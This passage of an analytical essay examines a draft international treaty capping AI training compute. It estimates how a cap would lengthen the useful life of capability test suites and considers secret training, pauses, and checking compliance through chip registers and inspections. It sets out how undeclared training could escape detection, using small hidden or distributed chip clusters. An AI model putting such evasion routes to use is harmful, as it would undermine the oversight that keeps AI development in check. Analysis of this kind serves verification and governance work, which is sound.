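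Under the draft, states would control or ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training methods that work across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

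Limits on algorithmic research are the hardest parts of the draft to enforce, because a few people can improve an algorithm without building anything visible to satellites. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely monitor such research, largely because it is politically and practically difficult. Interviews with researchers would also reveal less as AI agents took over more of the work, as they had already begun to do at Anthropic.

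### How a cap changes the useful life of a test suite

To estimate what a cap would do for testers, suppose first that states limit training compute at its present level and leave research alone. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the frontier's time horizon grows as a fixed power of effective compute, its yearly growth is proportional to

ln(c) + ln(a),

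where c is the factor by which training compute grows in a year and a is the factor for efficiency. A cap removes the first term, so the doubling time becomes

T′ = T × (ln c + ln a) / ln a.

If T is four months, c is 5 and a is 6, the doubling time rises to 4 × 3.40/1.79, or about 7.6 months. By the useful-life formula, the suite in the earlier example, which takes six months to build and has a longest task four times the frontier's horizon, would then stay useful for about nine months after release instead of two.

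| Efficiency growth per year | Doubling time under the cap (months) | Useful life after release (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| 6 times | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 16 times | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 60 times | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Compute growth is much more certain than efficiency growth, the other input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, and using four instead of five shortens the capped doubling time only from 7.6 to 7.1 months. The paper's own estimate of efficiency growth is a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37. Six is near the low end of the range Barnett reports, and sixteen is near its middle on a logarithmic scale.

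Whitfill and colleagues also tested the assumption that the horizon grows as a power of effective compute. They compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in one family share nearly the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the points fell close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. Each doubling of training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%.

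That slope is a reason to prefer the lower rows of the table. If effective compute grew 30 times a year, as the first calculation assumes, the slope implies a doubling time of 5.4 months. To match the four-month doubling time that testers have recently seen, efficiency would have to grow about 20 times a year. A cap would then lengthen the doubling time only to about 6.2 months, and the suite would last a little over six months after release. Two families of fairly small models are weak evidence for this, and the slope may be steeper for the largest ones.

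Even six months would be a great improvement, because the inspectorate would need one team building suites instead of three.

The cap also delays the point at which timing people on very long tasks takes so long that no test suite can have a useful life. If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, that point comes at about 120 hours, which the frontier would reach in about six months, starting from 40 hours. If it doubles every 7.6 months, the point comes at about 370 hours, which the frontier would reach in about two years.

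### If experiments need computing too

The calculation holds the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency constant under a cap. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments and that computing power limits how many they can run. In their main model, halving the growth of all research computing halves the growth of the horizon.

They also sketch a version in which progress depends on both researchers and computing. With their figures for OpenAI, including staff that grow 1.6 times a year, a cap on final training runs alone would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about 12 months. Also capping the total computing available for experiments would lengthen it to about 32 months, because only the extra staff would still add to progress. This version does not hold if AI agents can replace researchers, since developers could then expand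 their workforce by running more copies.

Past work suggests that small experiments can produce many algorithmic improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if researchers had never had more than eight H100s, half the number the MIRI draft lets anyone own without monitoring. If half of the yearly gain survived a strict cap, so that efficiency grew about 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold, the doubling time would be about 15 months. This estimate treats all 36 improvements as equally valuable, though a few of those that needed more compute may have mattered most.

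Developers would also respond to a cap. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on computing would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. If that investment raised efficiency growth from sixfold to tenfold a year, the doubling time under the cap would fall from 7.6 months to about 5.9.

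### Better use of the same model

Some gains in capability need no training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, divide these gains into three kinds in *Position*. *Inference gain* comes from letting a model use more computing on each task. *Systems gain* comes from the tools and instructions around the model. *Asset gain* comes from combining the model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data.

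Gains from inference alone can exceed those from a long period of progress under a cap. The British institute got a sevenfold increase in cyber horizon from a larger token budget, which would equal 21 months of progress at 7.6 months per doubling. Developers who could no longer train larger models would have a strong incentive to look for more such gains. Goemans and colleagues report that a new way of using extra computing brought a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

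Better tools cost less to build than a new model, and anyone can copy a method once it is published. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, became the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The MIRI draft is unclear on how far its research limits apply to work on agent tools. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. But the commentary says the ban should cover better algorithms for running models as well as for training them. Two treaty members could easily disagree about whether a new set of agent tools was legal.

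Testers can follow most of these gains because they can buy the same tokens and copy the same tools. Their test suites would still need enough very long tasks to measure the improvement, and results would go out of date even if the model had not changed. Asset gain is much harder to follow. An inspectorate will probably never have a government's secret list of software flaws, so it could not measure what that government's AI agents can do with it. Goemans and colleagues say that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. An inspectorate could report its results in the same form and repeat the tests every few months.

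They also consider the objection that better base models may remain the main source of progress. If so, a cap would remove more of the danger than this account suggests, and testers would have less to do between base models.

### Training in secret

A developer who trains above the cap in secret will not send the model to be tested, so the quality of the tests makes no difference. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

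A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, would pass the 10²⁴ cap in 12 days. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as were used to train DeepSeek-V3. If distributed training improves, someone could also spread the work over many small sites. Together, 100 groups of 16 chips would reach the cap in about a week, though with today's methods slow connections between the sites would make this take considerably longer. Barnett points out that companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on reducing this slowdown.

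Secret training on this scale would probably not produce the world's best model at first, because older and larger models would still exist. The risk grows as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be equivalent to nearly 2 × 10²⁶ of today's operations after one year and over 10²⁷ after two.

### A full pause

If every developer stopped training, the frontier would advance only through better use of existing models. An inspectorate with access to those models would catch up in roughly the time it takes to build one suite. It would have to measure the frontier at large token budgets before choosing task lengths. The example suite would be too easy from the start if its builders had measured the frontier only at small budgets.

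The inspectorate could fall behind again as soon as the pause ended. Suppose research continued during a one-year pause and efficiency grew sixfold. The first model trained afterwards with the same amount of computing would have a horizon about three times as long as the old frontier's. If developers had also kept buying chips at the old rate, the horizon would be eight times as long, and the example suite would be exhausted at once. Testers would need to spend the pause building tasks for the models that would follow, with enough warning of its end to finish them.

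The pause would have to include nearly every country that can train strong models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

### A cap below today's frontier

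The MIRI draft would give testers nearly as much relief as a full pause, for as long as its research limits worked. Developers could train new models, but those would be weaker than the best existing ones. If the best existing model took R times as much effective compute as the cap allows, and the effective compute available under the cap grew by a factor of a each year, a new model would match it after ln(R)/ln(a) years.

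Developers rarely publish their training compute, but if today's best models took 10²⁷ operations, R would be 1,000. With no limits on research, new models would then catch up after about 6.3 years if efficiency tripled every year, 3.9 years if it grew sixfold and 2.5 years if it grew sixteenfold. Effective research limits would lengthen all three times. New models could catch up sooner by training on the outputs of stronger ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions this as a way for small models to perform like larger ones.

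An inspectorate would catch up comfortably under such a cap. It would need thorough results for perhaps a few dozen existing models, and could then spend most of its testing budget on repeating those tests with better tools. At current prices of up to $2.2 million a campaign, testing 30 existing models once would cost at most $66 million, which the inspectorate could spread over two or three years.

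A cap at today's frontier would help less. As long as developers kept releasing models better than any before, the inspectorate would have to keep replacing its test suites. The inspectorate would keep pace if efficiency grew 3- to 16-fold a year, but it would depend on early access to every new model, as it does now.

### A cap that binds the evaluator model

A cap that applied to everyone would stop the inspectorate's own agents from improving, so testers could no longer hope that each new model would write tests faster than the last. Suppose that without a cap, better agents cut the time to build a suite from six months to three. At a four-month doubling time, the example suite would then last five months after release. With a cap and no faster agents it would last about nine, so the testers would still be better off with the cap. Faster agents alone couldn't change that, because without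 a cap even a suite built instantly would last only eight months, or two doublings of the horizon.

The evaluator gap would also matter less if the frontier's horizon doubled more slowly. If an inspectorate's agents trail the best model by ten months, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in that time when it doubles every four months, but about 2.5 times when it doubles every 7.6 months.

Under a cap below the frontier, however, open-weight developers would have to stop at the cap too, so the best open-weight model would stay as far behind the best closed one as it was on the day the treaty took effect. The inspectorate could improve an open-weight model by training it further. The MIRI draft would allow up to 10²³ operations for this, which is about ten weeks' work for 16 H100s. The inspectorate could also give its agents larger token budgets.

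An exception in the draft might solve the problem. The technical body could permit training above the cap for safety evaluations, under its own supervision and subject to a veto by the United States or China. But an evaluator trained well above the frontier would be the most capable model in the world, the kind of model the treaty exists to prevent. Somebody would have to test it, guard its parameters and persuade both countries that neither could use it for anything else. Using a weaker evaluator and waiting longer for results would be safer, and the wait would be acceptable if the treaty had slowed frontier development.

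### From testing models to checking chips

Once a treaty capped training compute below the frontier, declared models would be a small part of the danger, because they would be weaker than models people already use and inspectors would have read their training code. Undeclared training runs would be the larger danger. The inspectorate would therefore need fewer people who can write hard cyber tasks and more who can count chips and check how owners use them.

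*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors might check compliance with a cap. A data centre would keep a register of the work its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted. The owner would then have to show that the remaining, unverified time was too short for a forbidden run. This is hard to do under a low cap. A centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 2.8 hours, at the speed assumed for the 16-chip limit. To rule out a single forbidden run in a year, its owner would have to account for all but 0.03% of the chips' time.

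Physical limits would be more practical than perfect records. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links and very slow links to the outside. The group would need about three months to reach 10²⁴ operations on its own, which would give inspectors time to notice. Inspectors could visit sites, count chips and install cameras immediately, but Scher and Thiergart expect most of the more technical methods to take years to develop.

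AI agents could still help by comparing declared code with the list of approved techniques, looking for odd patterns in the registers and choosing which jobs to rerun. But an agent that made mistakes in 1% of its checks would miss far more than 0.03% of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate a model without showing its parameters to either, but no such system exists yet.

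Under the MIRI draft, disputes over access would be about buildings. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. The council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each of these two countries' intelligence services to watch the other country, and either country could leave the treaty with a year's notice. A smaller member without satellites would have to trust much of what the two countries reported finding.

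The inspectorate would still urgently need to test existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed these to stay in use because, in August 2025, running them did not obviously seem enough to advance superintelligence substantially. A year later, OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities critical, and agents were doing much more of the companies' research. A limit on training comes too late for a dangerous model that is already in use. States would have to monitor what people run on far smaller groups of chips, because a model trained on 10,000 or more processors can run on a few. They couldn't rely on the model's owner to delete it either. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open-weight models fit in about a terabyte, and that nobody can prove no copy remains.
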